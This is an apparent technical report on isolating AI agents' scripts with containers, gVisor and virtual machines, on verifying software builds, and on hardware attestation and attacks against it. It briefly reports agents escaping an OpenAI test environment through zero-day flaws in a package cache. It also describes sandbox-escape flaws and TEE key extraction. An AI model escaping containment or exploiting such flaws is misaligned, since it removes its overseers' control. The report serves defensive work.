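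Containers go further by giving processes their own files, process numbers and network connections. A feature called cgroups limits how much memory and processor time those processes can use. A container runtime sets this up before the first process starts. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes commonly use runc, which usually has administrator rights on the host. Processes in the container still call the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let them escape the container too.

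A container's settings also matter. For example, a user namespace gives the container's administrator only an ordinary account's rights outside the container. Sarai (2025), a maintainer of runc, reports in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that the makers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without this setting fundamentally insecure, so they don't count escapes from them as security flaws.

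gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. The script's system calls go to a program called the Sentry, which has its own code for every call it supports. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a system call straight through to the host. It can make only a short list of host calls itself, and a helper process called the Gofer manages access to files. In gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020), the developers explain that they assume an attacker will take over the Sentry. They therefore surround it with ordinary Linux restrictions, so an escape usually requires at least two flaws.

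gVisor's developers leave several threats to other protections. They offer little defence against side channels, which leak data through timing or through shared parts of the processor. They rely on cgroups to stop a script from exhausting the machine, and on separate rules to control the network. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* also excludes operators' mistakes. If the company shares the wrong folder with a sandbox, a script that reads the folder isn't exploiting a gVisor flaw. In Kubernetes, all the containers in a pod (a group that runs together) share one Sentry, so the company would need a separate pod for each client.

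A virtual machine gives the script its own kernel, the guest kernel, on simulated hardware. Processor features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel, manages those features, and a program called a virtual machine monitor simulates devices such as the disk. Firecracker, a monitor from AWS, simulates only a few simple devices, which leaves less code to attack. *Firecracker*, the paper on its design, reports that AWS uses it to handle trillions of requests a month. A companion program, the jailer, confines the monitor in case the script escapes from the guest.

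Firecracker's developers say its security depends on a well-configured Linux host, and they publish a recommended setup. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* found that this setup did not prevent some side-channel attacks. The tests used an older Intel processor and Firecracker versions up to 1.4.0, from 2023, so results may differ on current systems.

| Kind | Code that must be correct | Cost in speed | GPU access |
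|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Host kernel | Very small | Normal, if the rules allow the device |
| Container | Host kernel, container runtime and the service that controls it | Very small | Through NVIDIA's container toolkit |
| gVisor | Either the Sentry, or the restrictions around it and the host code they leave reachable | Noticeable for scripts that make many system calls, small for pure calculation | Some NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions |
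| Firecracker | Processor, KVM, and either the monitor or the jailer | Small once running, but each guest needs memory for its own kernel | Not among its usual devices; some other monitors can give a guest a whole GPU |

gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a sandbox safer by itself, because the code that supports a virtual machine can also have flaws. They have a competing product to promote, but the KVM flaws of 2026 support their argument.

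### Defects in sandbox software

Sandbox software is a dependency like any other, and its developers make ordinary programming mistakes. This table gives the main examples since 2024, with severity scores out of 10:

| Software and flaw | Made public | Kind of defect | Affected versions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | January 2024 | Leaked file handle | Up to 1.1.11 | 8.6 |
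| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Race condition | Up to 1.16.1 | 9.0 |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Race condition | Up to 1.17.3 | 8.3 |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Untrusted search path | Up to 1.17.7 | 9.0 |
| runc, three related flaws | November 2025 | Race conditions and misdirected writes | Nearly all before 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 | 7.3 each |
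| Firecracker's jailer, CVE-2026-1386 | January 2026 | Link following | Up to 1.13.1, and 1.14.0 | Not scored by AWS |
| Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 | April 2026 | Out-of-bounds write | 1.13.0 to 1.14.3, and 1.15.0 | 8.7 |
| runc, CVE-2026-41579 | June 2026 | Link following | Before 1.3.6 and 1.4.3 | 3.3 |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Race condition | Up to 1.19.0 | 8.5 |
| KVM, CVE-2026-53359 | July 2026 | Use of freed memory | Linux kernels since 2010 | 8.4 |

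Many of these flaws are mistakes in handling files. In this kind of race condition, a program checks a file, but somebody can replace the file before the program uses it. In link following, a program follows a shortcut to a file it should not access. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Anthropic package* (2026) lists a similar race in the Anthropic Python SDK tool that is meant to keep a model's saved notes inside one folder. The company should therefore be as careful with a "sandbox" inside a Python package as with a container runtime.

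The scores are only a rough guide because they come from different organisations and two versions of the scoring system. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* gives the 9.0 for 2024, and the UAE Cyber Security Council gives the 8.3 for February 2025, both on the older version. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) uses the newer one. Sarai scored the November flaws from runc's point of view and expects much higher scores for networked systems such as Docker and Kubernetes. Sarai's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) gives the June flaw a low score because it permits only minor changes to the host's files. That flaw exposed Podman and containerd users but not Docker users.

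These flaws took weeks to fix. Wiz reported the 2024 toolkit flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September, and NVIDIA released a fix 25 days later. Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Container Toolkit · CVE-2025-23359* describes the February 2025 flaw as a way around an earlier fix. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) dates the report of the critical July flaw to 5 June. NVIDIA first published its bulletin 40 days later, on 15 July, according to the copy in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025). For the November runc flaws, software vendors received the advisory 20 days before the public did.

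The company also needs to know who could exploit each flaw. To use the three November runc flaws, an attacker must control a container's image or its mount settings, which decide what files the container receives. The toolkit's 2024 flaw requires a crafted image. A script in a container that the company has already started from a checked image with fixed settings can't meet these conditions. But until the company replaces the "latest" tag on its sandbox image, anyone who can push to that tag can meet at least one of them.

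The Firecracker flaw of April is more worrying in this respect because the attack starts inside the guest. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the attacker needs administrator rights in the guest, and the operator must have switched on an optional way of connecting devices. Running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. Anthropic reported the flaw, and AWS fixed it in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. The January flaw affected the jailer, Firecracker's second line of defence. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) recommends that operators who can't update restrict access to the jailer's folder.

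Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three flaws in KVM in the summer of 2026. The first, in June, allows an escape from virtual machines on Arm processors (The Hacker News, 2026). The second, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), was disclosed on 6 July and affects Intel and AMD processors. Ubuntu scores it 8.4, and it involves nested virtualization, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own (Arnold, 2026). The third, Zapscape, was disclosed in August and is in the same part of KVM as Januscape. Like Januscape, it puts a host at risk only if untrusted guests can use nested virtualization (The Hacker News, 2026).

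Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* therefore recommends turning the feature off. The company's scripts don't use it, so the company loses nothing by doing this, and it would have been protected from the Intel and AMD flaws before anyone had found either one.

gVisor isn't in the table, but this is weak evidence that it has fewer flaws. Its developers generally assign a CVE number only to problems that cross the sandbox's boundary, so a flaw that compromises the Sentry but doesn't get past the restrictions around it may never receive one.

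### Why GPU access adds trusted code

Part of the GPU's driver runs in the host's kernel, so a container that can use the GPU can reach a large body of code that other containers can't. NVIDIA's container toolkit adds more code. It has administrator rights, and what it does with them depends partly on settings in the container's image.

AI service providers often let several customers share a GPU, and Wiz's researchers wanted to know whether one customer could reach another's models or data. They noticed how much of the toolkit an attacker could reach, decided to study that first, and found the 2024 flaw. They concluded that every design needs at least one barrier between customers that is stronger than a container, such as virtualization.

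Stronger sandboxes also lose some of their advantage when they have GPU access. gVisor normally doesn't pass device-specific requests to the host, but GPU programs can't work without them. Its GPU support therefore forwards an approved set of these requests to the host's driver, so the sandbox's security again depends on that part of the driver being correct. An operator can instead give a virtual machine a whole GPU. But a GPU can read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor, so the operator then depends on a hardware component called an IOMMU to restrict the GPU to the virtual machine's memory.

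The company can avoid most of these problems by running the model on one machine and the scripts on another that has no GPU, driver or toolkit. Only the model needs a GPU, since the scripts just add up columns and draw charts, which an ordinary processor can do. With no toolkit on their machine, the scripts can't use a toolkit flaw to escape the sandbox. The loader code from the model's repository still runs on the machine with the GPU, so the company has to keep the toolkit there up to date and keep credentials off the machine.

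### Network filters and package caches

If a script can send a spreadsheet over the network, it can break the company's promise to its clients without escaping from its sandbox. It may also be able to attack a vulnerable service on the host without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. The sandbox therefore includes the network filter and every server that the filter allows a script to reach.

The filter has to run outside the sandbox, so that a script with administrator rights inside the sandbox can't change it. It should cover both versions of the internet protocol, because operators sometimes write rules for IPv4 and forget IPv6. It should also block ordinary DNS lookups, which translate names into addresses, because a script can hide data in the name it looks up and so send that data to outside servers. Allowing all of GitHub is also risky, as the Hades malware showed.

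Giving a sandbox access to a package cache carries risk, even though the cache offers only packages. The cache accepts requests from the sandbox, often holds credentials, and usually has its own internet connection. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* reports that in July 2026, agents got out of an OpenAI test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package cache that was its only permitted route out.

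The company can do without a cache in the sandbox. When its developers build the base image, they can install the packages that scripts commonly need, then run each script with no network connection. If a script needs another package, it fails, and a developer decides whether to add that package to the next image.

An agent that must install packages while it works can get them from a server that holds copies of approved files and has no route to the internet. A developer copies new files to this server from the company's mirror. An attacker who takes over the server can't send anything to the internet but could give other sandboxes malicious packages.

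### Checking the version and the settings

Suppose the company chooses gVisor for its scripts. It first records the exact version of gVisor's runtime program, `runsc`, and the program's SHA-256 digest. If it installs `runsc` through the Linux distribution's package manager, that tool checks the signature on the package or repository, unless somebody has switched the check off. For the image, the company can use `cosign`, Sigstore's tool for containers:

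`cosign verify --certificate-identity <identity> --certificate-oidc-issuer <provider> <image>@sha256:<digest>`

The company has to decide in advance which signer's identity it accepts, as with model signatures. If the publisher doesn't sign the image, the company can build its own from a base it has checked and sign the result.

It can then start each script with a command like this:

`docker run --rm --runtime=runsc --network=none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --user 65534 --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt=no-new-privileges --pids-limit=256 --memory=2g -v <client folder>:/data:ro <image>@sha256:<digest> python /data/task.py`

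The script runs in gVisor as an unprivileged user, without a network connection. It can read one client's folder and write only to temporary storage, and Docker limits its memory and the number of processes it can start. The agent reads the script's printed output. The command specifies the image by its digest, so Docker can't substitute a newer image.

The company should check the running sandbox's settings as well as the command that starts it, because another configuration file may override what a developer intended. gVisor's developers give the example of an attacker with administrator rights on the host who changes Docker's configuration so that the name `runsc` no longer starts gVisor. They don't count this as a gVisor flaw, so the company has to detect it. Docker's `inspect` command lists each container's settings and shared folders. A developer can also run `dmesg`, which prints kernel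 messages, inside the sandbox. In gVisor it prints the Sentry's messages instead of the host's. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could also fake this output, so stronger proof requires a hardware-signed report.

### Testing the boundary

The company should next try to do what the sandbox forbids. Each test needs a control, which is the same action in a place where it should succeed. Otherwise, a test can pass for the wrong reason. For example, if the outside server is down, a connection from the sandbox will fail even if the network filter doesn't work.

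| Attempt inside the sandbox | Expected result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a marker file in another client's folder | File not found | The host can read it |
| Open Docker's control socket, which gives control of the host | Not found | It exists on the host |
| Connect to a test server on the internet, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Fails | The server answers another machine |
| Look up the test server's name | Fails | The lookup works elsewhere |
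| Connect to the company's database | Fails | The application can connect |
| Connect to the cloud provider's metadata address, which may supply credentials | Fails | The host gets an answer |
| Change a file in the image | Refused | Writing to `/tmp` works |
| Start 300 processes | Stops at the limit | Other sandboxes keep working |

The tests should run automatically whenever the image, the runtime, the kernel or a setting changes, even when the change is a security update. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) fixed the three runc flaws on 4 November 2025 but introduced new faults, which *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected 20 days later.

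These tests are good at finding configuration mistakes, such as a forgotten shared folder or a firewall rule that covers only IPv4. They can't rule out flaws in the software, because every attempt in the table uses the system in an ordinary way. Januscape had been in the Linux kernel since 2010, so a vulnerable host could have passed tests like these for 16 years. A few fixed attempts also can't show what a capable model would find if it spent hours looking.

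### Keeping up with advisories

The company needs to follow security notices for each part of the sandbox: the kernel, the container runtime, gVisor and, on the model's machine, the GPU driver and toolkit. It should read notices from both the software's developers and its Linux distribution, because the two can release fixes at different times. The kernel's developers released fixed versions for Januscape on 4 July, two days before the public disclosure. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that Talos Linux, a system for Kubernetes machines, still had no release with the fixed kernel, although a working exploit was already public.

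The toolkit flaw CVE-2026-24260 became public on 1 July 2026, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. Amazon published an advisory for its own distribution 19 days later (AWS, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297*, 2026). Red Hat had no workaround that met its standards, so a user waiting for a fixed package could do little except stop running untrusted containers on the affected machine.

A company that pins a version also has to know when support for it ends. When runc's maintainers released version 1.4.0, they announced that the 1.2 series would receive only fixes for severe flaws and lose all support at the end of April 2026. After that date, a pinned 1.2 release will still match its digest, but any flaws discovered in it will probably not be fixed. The inventory should therefore give an end-of-support date for each part of the sandbox.

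### Adding a second, different layer

A second layer of protection is most useful if one flaw can't defeat both layers. gVisor's developers follow a Google principle that a system should have two layers of protection, each requiring a different compromise to break. A container with a seccomp filter doesn't fully meet this standard, because the host's kernel enforces both the container's isolation and the filter.

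Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a and b are the chances that an attacker breaks each layer through its own flaws in a given year, and s is the chance that a flaw in a shared component breaks both. If these events are independent, the chance that both layers fail is

s + (1 − s) × a × b

If a and b are each 5% and the layers share no components, the result is 0.25%. If s is 1%, the result rises to about 1.25%, five times as high. Strengthening either layer then helps very little, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared component.

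Running gVisor inside a virtual machine is a sensible choice for the company. To escape, a script would have to get past the Sentry and the Linux restrictions around it, and then past the virtual machine. The two layers still share the processor, and neither stops data from leaving if the network filter lets it through. Cloud providers usually rent out virtual machines, so if the company uses one, it may already have the outer layer. gVisor can run there without nested virtualization, whereas Firecracker would need that feature or a whole physical server.

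The virtual machine protects clients from one another only if each client has its own. If several clients' sandboxes share one, a script that escapes from gVisor could read all their spreadsheets without also having to escape the virtual machine. The company could create a virtual machine for each client when work arrives and delete it afterwards, which would add a short delay and use more memory. It should also keep credentials out of these machines, so that an attacker who escapes from gVisor can't find any there to use on other systems.

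### Formally verified isolation

Tests can only sample a sandbox's behaviour, but a mathematical proof can cover all of it, under stated assumptions. The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel with roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009, a team at the Australian research institute NICTA completed a proof, checked by computer, that seL4's C code does only what its specification permits:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours that the specification permits

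The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the specification never permits a certain failure, the code can't produce it. This rules out classes of mistakes, including the out-of-bounds write in Firecracker and the use of freed memory in KVM. Later proofs show that a correctly configured system isolates programs, so one can't change or read another's data without permission. For some processors, researchers have also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

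The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The processor and memory work as their manuals describe, which excludes hardware faults and undocumented flaws.
- The start-up code and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are trustworthy, or an IOMMU confines them.
- Whoever configured the system gave each program the right permissions.
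- Secrets don't leak through timing, which the proof of confidentiality leaves out.

The established proofs also mostly cover a kernel running on a single processor core. The original project took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing its methods. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and changes every day, so a similar proof for all of it isn't realistic.

seL4 can't run the company's Python scripts by itself because it provides only the most basic services. The company could run Linux in a separate virtual machine for each client and use seL4 to keep those machines apart. An attacker who took over one client's Linux system would then face a kernel with far fewer places for a flaw. But the proofs wouldn't cover the virtual machine monitor, the device drivers or the network filter, and the company would need specialists to build and maintain the system. seL4 is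 a better fit for equipment with few devices and a fixed set of programs, such as a drone's flight computer, where the proofs cover more of the code that matters.

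## Proving which software is running

The company has checked its files and tested its sandbox, but an intruder could have replaced the programs it used, such as `cosign`. It still needs to know whether a finished program matches its published source code, and whether a running machine has loaded the files the company approved.

### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson explained how to give a program a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. His example was the login program of Unix, the operating system he had helped create. The attack uses the C compiler, which turns source code in the language C into programs that a computer can run:

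1. Thompson adds a test to the compiler's source code. If the compiler is working on the login program, it inserts code that also accepts a password only he knows.
2. He adds a second test. If the compiler is working on a new copy of the C compiler, it inserts both tests into that copy.
3. He compiles this source code and installs the result as the system's official compiler.
4. He deletes both tests from the source code.

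The compiler's own source code is in C, so people use the installed compiler to build the next version. After the fourth step, they compile clean source code and still get a compiler that contains both tests. If someone suspects the login program, reads its source code and the compiler's, and recompiles both, the backdoor will still be there. The second test has to insert a copy of itself, so Thompson began the lecture with a program that prints its own source code, to show that this is possible.

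Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out using a computer, since nobody writes a compiler and designs a processor alone. A narrower and more useful lesson is that reading source code shows what a program should do, but not what the compiled program does. Thompson added that the same trick would work in lower-level software, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

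### Rebuilding a program to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source code, with the same tools, gets the same file byte for byte. Independent parties can then rebuild a package and compare its digest with that of the publisher's file. If an intruder controls only the publisher's build system, any file they alter will fail this check. A provenance attestation is weaker because it comes from the build system. If LiteLLM's build had been reproducible, rebuilding version 1.107.0 from the clean tag would have exposed every altered file, including compiled ones.

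In practice, two honest builds often differ:

| What someone rebuilds | Why the result differs | What helps | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel with only Python code | The ZIP archive records each file's time and order | A fixed date, set with `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, and sorted files | Very little |
| Wheel with compiled code | Compiler versions, folder names and bundled libraries vary, and the installer may fetch newer build tools | A container image with every tool pinned | The publisher has to share that image |
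| GPU code | Compilers can add generated names, and some tools time several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest | Pinned tools, with the timing step off | NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of important parts |
| Trained weights | The order of additions, the random numbers and the hardware vary | Fixed seeds, deterministic settings and identical machines | Repeating the training costs about as much as the original |

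The order of additions matters because computers round their results. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two ones first gives a total of 2,050. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of cores, which may finish in a different order each time. Training repeats such sums billions of times, so the differences grow until the final weights have different digests.

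Reproducible builds alone don't defeat Thompson's attack. If all the rebuilders use the same infected compiler, they get the same malicious program and their digests match.

### Using a second compiler

David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, exposes the infected compiler. Suppose A is the compiler under suspicion, s is its source code, and T is a second compiler from an unrelated project. The tester does the following:

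1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, B.
2. Compile s with B. The result is another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

B will differ from A because T translates the same source code into different instructions. But B should behave as s describes, so when B compiles s, its output, C, should be identical to what an untampered A would produce. If A contains Thompson's two tests, C will lack them and the comparison will fail.

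The main assumption is that T has no hidden code that recognises s and inserts the same backdoor. T may be slow, old or even malicious in other ways. An attacker therefore has to plant matching backdoors in both compilers in advance, which is much harder than infecting one. The builds also have to be reproducible, or a harmless difference will look like an attack.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler in 2005 and later on GCC, the compiler used to build much of Linux. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source. The company can't apply the method to the closed parts of NVIDIA's GPU compiler, because outsiders don't have the source code to compile.

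### A check just before loading

Even if the company has a good file, a machine may load a different one. The company's application verifies its model signature each time it starts, but that signature doesn't cover the installed packages, which can change while the model file stays the same.

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that checks both the model file and the software environment. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a second file with the model's SHA-256 digest, the Python version and the versions of selected packages. Before loading the model, it compares these records with the current file and machine. It stops the load if the digest doesn't match, but by default only warns about changed packages, since many updates are harmless.

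Dhekne tested 14 planned changes to the software around a model. Modelstamp reported the right package in all ten cases that involved a relevant update, and nothing in the four others, one of which changed six unrelated packages at once. In eight further tests, she altered or replaced the files:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Model altered | Rejected |
| Recorded digest altered | Rejected |
| Signed files replaced with unsigned ones | Rejected |
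| Replacement signed with an unknown key | Rejected |
| Model and its unsigned record both replaced | Accepted |
| Model's description altered in an unsigned record | Accepted |
| Replacement signed by someone with the shared key | Accepted |
| Older signed version put back | Accepted |

Dhekne predicted all eight results. She presents them as evidence that the library follows its design and warns against reading them as detection rates. The four accepted changes show why a public-key signature and a list of approved versions are still needed. Modelstamp's "signature" is an HMAC, so anyone who can check it can also forge it.

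Checking a 1-gibibyte file took 3.3 seconds, about as fast as the slowest hashing in Gan and Ghodsi's tests. The version Dhekne tested suits small statistical models better than the company's language model, because it saves models with pickle or a related format and its list of nine packages doesn't include PyTorch or Transformers. The company could copy the idea by comparing the installed packages with its lockfile at each startup.

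Dhekne assumes that an attacker can't change Modelstamp itself or the Python interpreter that runs it. Any check that runs on an ordinary machine is vulnerable to this kind of attack, because someone who controls the machine can also alter the check.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation moves part of the check into hardware. It produces a report, signed by the hardware, that lists which software a distant machine has loaded. The procedure has four steps:

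1. **Measure.** The machine starts from code that its owner can't change. Before each component runs, the code already running computes the component's digest and adds it to a protected register.
2. **Sign.** The verifier sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs the number and the measurements with a private key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. **Compare.** The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurements with reference values, which it must have obtained in advance.
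4. **Release.** If everything matches, the verifier sends the machine its secrets, such as a database password or a client's spreadsheet.

A common way to add a digest to the register is

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next component)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. Software can add to the register but can't set it directly, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the record of how it was loaded. The random number prevents an attacker from sending an old report, the trick that worked against Modelstamp.

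Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, in which the processor protects a virtual machine's memory from the rest of the computer, including the cloud provider's software. Intel's version is called TDX, AMD's is called SEV-SNP and Arm's is called CCA. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a similar mode and sign reports on their firmware and settings. A company that runs a model on such a GPU has to check the processor's report and the GPU's, and confirm that they come from the same computer.

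These measurements normally cover the software that starts the machine, and the weights arrive later. The company can include them through a 64-byte field that software may fill in when it requests an Intel or AMD report. The loader puts this value there:

SHA-256(n ‖ k ‖ w)

Here n is the verifier's random number, k is the virtual machine's public key, and w is the digest of the manifest that lists the model's files. The verifier already has n and the approved w, receives k with the report, and recomputes the value. It then encrypts its data so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This stops an attacker from forwarding a genuine machine's report and reading the data on a different machine.

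The loader computes w, not the hardware, so w is only as trustworthy as the loader, whose own digest must be among the measurements. The loader should also hash the same bytes that it copies into protected memory. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads it again, someone could swap the file in between, as in the race conditions that affected NVIDIA's container toolkit.

The company also needs reference values for everything else in the report. Reproducible builds help because the company can rebuild the software itself and calculate what a machine that hasn't been tampered with should report.

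### AgenTEE, a research design

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to an AI agent on a phone or similar device. The agent's code, the model and each outside application run in separate protected virtual machines, because their makers may not trust one another or the device's operating system.

Each virtual machine starts from a public image that contains no secrets. It opens an encrypted connection to its owner and presents a signed report. The model's developer sends the weights only after checking the report. The developer doesn't need the report to include a digest of the weights, because it knows which weights it sent. A user who wanted proof of the model's identity would need the digest.

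The virtual machines depend on about 27,000 lines of Arm's protected management software, instead of the roughly 300,000 lines in an ordinary hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. No commercial chip with Arm's CCA was available, so the team used a prototype on a small development board. The team ran two small models without a GPU and took the median of nine queries for each setup. Total response time was at most 5.14% longer than with ordinary processes. One chatbot took 290 seconds instead of 278. The model's own computation slowed by up to 6.57%, which the paper's headline figure of "less than 5.15%" does not include.

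The results show that isolation adds little overhead on this board. They are much weaker evidence of security, because the team didn't attack the system. The design is also meant to protect developers' secrets on devices that malicious users may control, but it excludes physical attacks. This is a large exception, because someone who owns the device can open it at leisure.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

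Apple has used attestation at scale since 2024. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. These servers run only code that Apple has signed, and the mechanism that protects the code's integrity also protects the model files.

Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public transparency log. The user's device checks a server's report against that log and encrypts the request only for servers that match. If an Apple employee put altered software on one server, that server would therefore receive no requests unless Apple added the altered version to the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac.

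A release may appear in the log before anyone can inspect it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a relevant update becomes available. It publishes finished programs and only part of the source code, so outsiders generally can't rebuild a release and compare digests. Apple also designs the servers, the devices and the program that checks the reports. The system protects well against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but users still have to trust Apple as a company, with outside researchers as a check on it.

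Those researchers do find flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security firm Sentry (unrelated to the gVisor component of the same name), reports a path traversal flaw, which lets a crafted file path lead outside the intended folder, in Private Cloud Compute. The researcher received $150,000. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw, because the vulnerable program was exactly the one Apple had approved.

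Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these servers combine Intel's TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation of any component that could leak user data must rely on at least two roots of trust from different manufacturers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

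### Stealing the key that signs the reports

Attestation replaces trust in a cloud provider's software with trust in the hardware's manufacturer. If a thief obtains a certified signing key, every later check can pass on an unprotected machine.

*Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the TEE.fail attack, shows how to steal such a key from a server with an Intel processor. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They fit an interposer, a small circuit board that lets other equipment record the traffic, between the processor and one memory module. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but this team built one for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

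The recorded data is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same. When Intel's protected software signs something, it looks up numbers in a table in an order that depends on a secret. The researchers recorded what each encrypted table entry looked like, then watched which ones the software fetched. They worked out the private key from a single signature. The server had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, throughout.

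With this key, the researchers could sign a false report on any computer. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in another machine as their own, and ran GPU programs without protection while passing both checks. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious, but it is different from stealing the key that signs AMD's reports.

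Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as targets and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode updates cannot change the encryption in current processors, so the attack will probably remain possible for years.

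The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a data centre with guards and locked cabinets, but harder to defend where the system is meant to keep out the person with physical access. The researchers broke BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem. BuilderNet's server operators could profit from reading the data inside their machines. Anyone can also buy a server and steal its key at home, and a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor can't distinguish that server from one in a data centre.

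### Attacks that need only software

AMD does intend to protect against a malicious cloud provider's software, and that protection has failed too. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, both of which AMD treats as untrusted. When the machine starts, AMD's security processor writes a table that records who may use each part of memory. The malicious firmware redirects those writes so they never reach the table. The processor then treats protection as on, while the attacker can read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge its reports.

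The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD acknowledged it and planned to list it as CVE-2025-54510. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that starts from the hypervisor.

| Attack | Access needed | Systems affected | Within the manufacturer's threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | No |
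| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical | Newer Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 with DDR5 memory; NVIDIA GPUs through forged Intel reports | No |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes |
| BreakFAST, 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes |

The last two rows matter more to the company. An intruder in the cloud provider's management system is more likely than an attacker who physically tampers with the hardware, and attestation is supposed to stop that intruder.

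### What the company should require

Attestation is worth the effort if the company rents its machines and wants to protect clients' spreadsheets from the provider's administrators. If the model runs on a server in the company's own locked room, signed software and good access controls provide most of the benefit with less work.

The company should send a spreadsheet to a rented machine only after its verifier, which runs elsewhere, has checked the processor's report, the GPU's report and the digest of the model's manifest. The verifier should reject firmware versions with known flaws, including any still vulnerable to the Fabricked attack.

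The company should also accept reports only from a list of specific processors. Intel notes that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation. If the cloud provider supplies that list, an attacker can't use a key stolen from a home server against the company. A key stolen inside the provider's data centre would still work, so the company has to ask who can physically reach the machines and how the provider would detect an added circuit board.

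## Deciding what to leave out of scope and saying so

Even after all these checks, a package's maintainer, the processor's manufacturer or someone in the provider's data centre could break the company's promise to its clients. The company can't defend against all of them, so its security design has to leave some attacks out of scope by stating that it doesn't try to prevent them. Researchers do the same in a threat model, the part of a paper that describes the attackers and lists the components a design relies on.

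### What published designs trust

Eight threat models for AI agents treat weights, packages and sandboxes in very different ways. They are examples, not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each approach is.

Four of them belong to systems that control an agent's actions. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the program that carries out an agent's actions) that checks each one against the agent's permissions. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sets rules for skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* covers software that enforces an organisation's policies on its agents.

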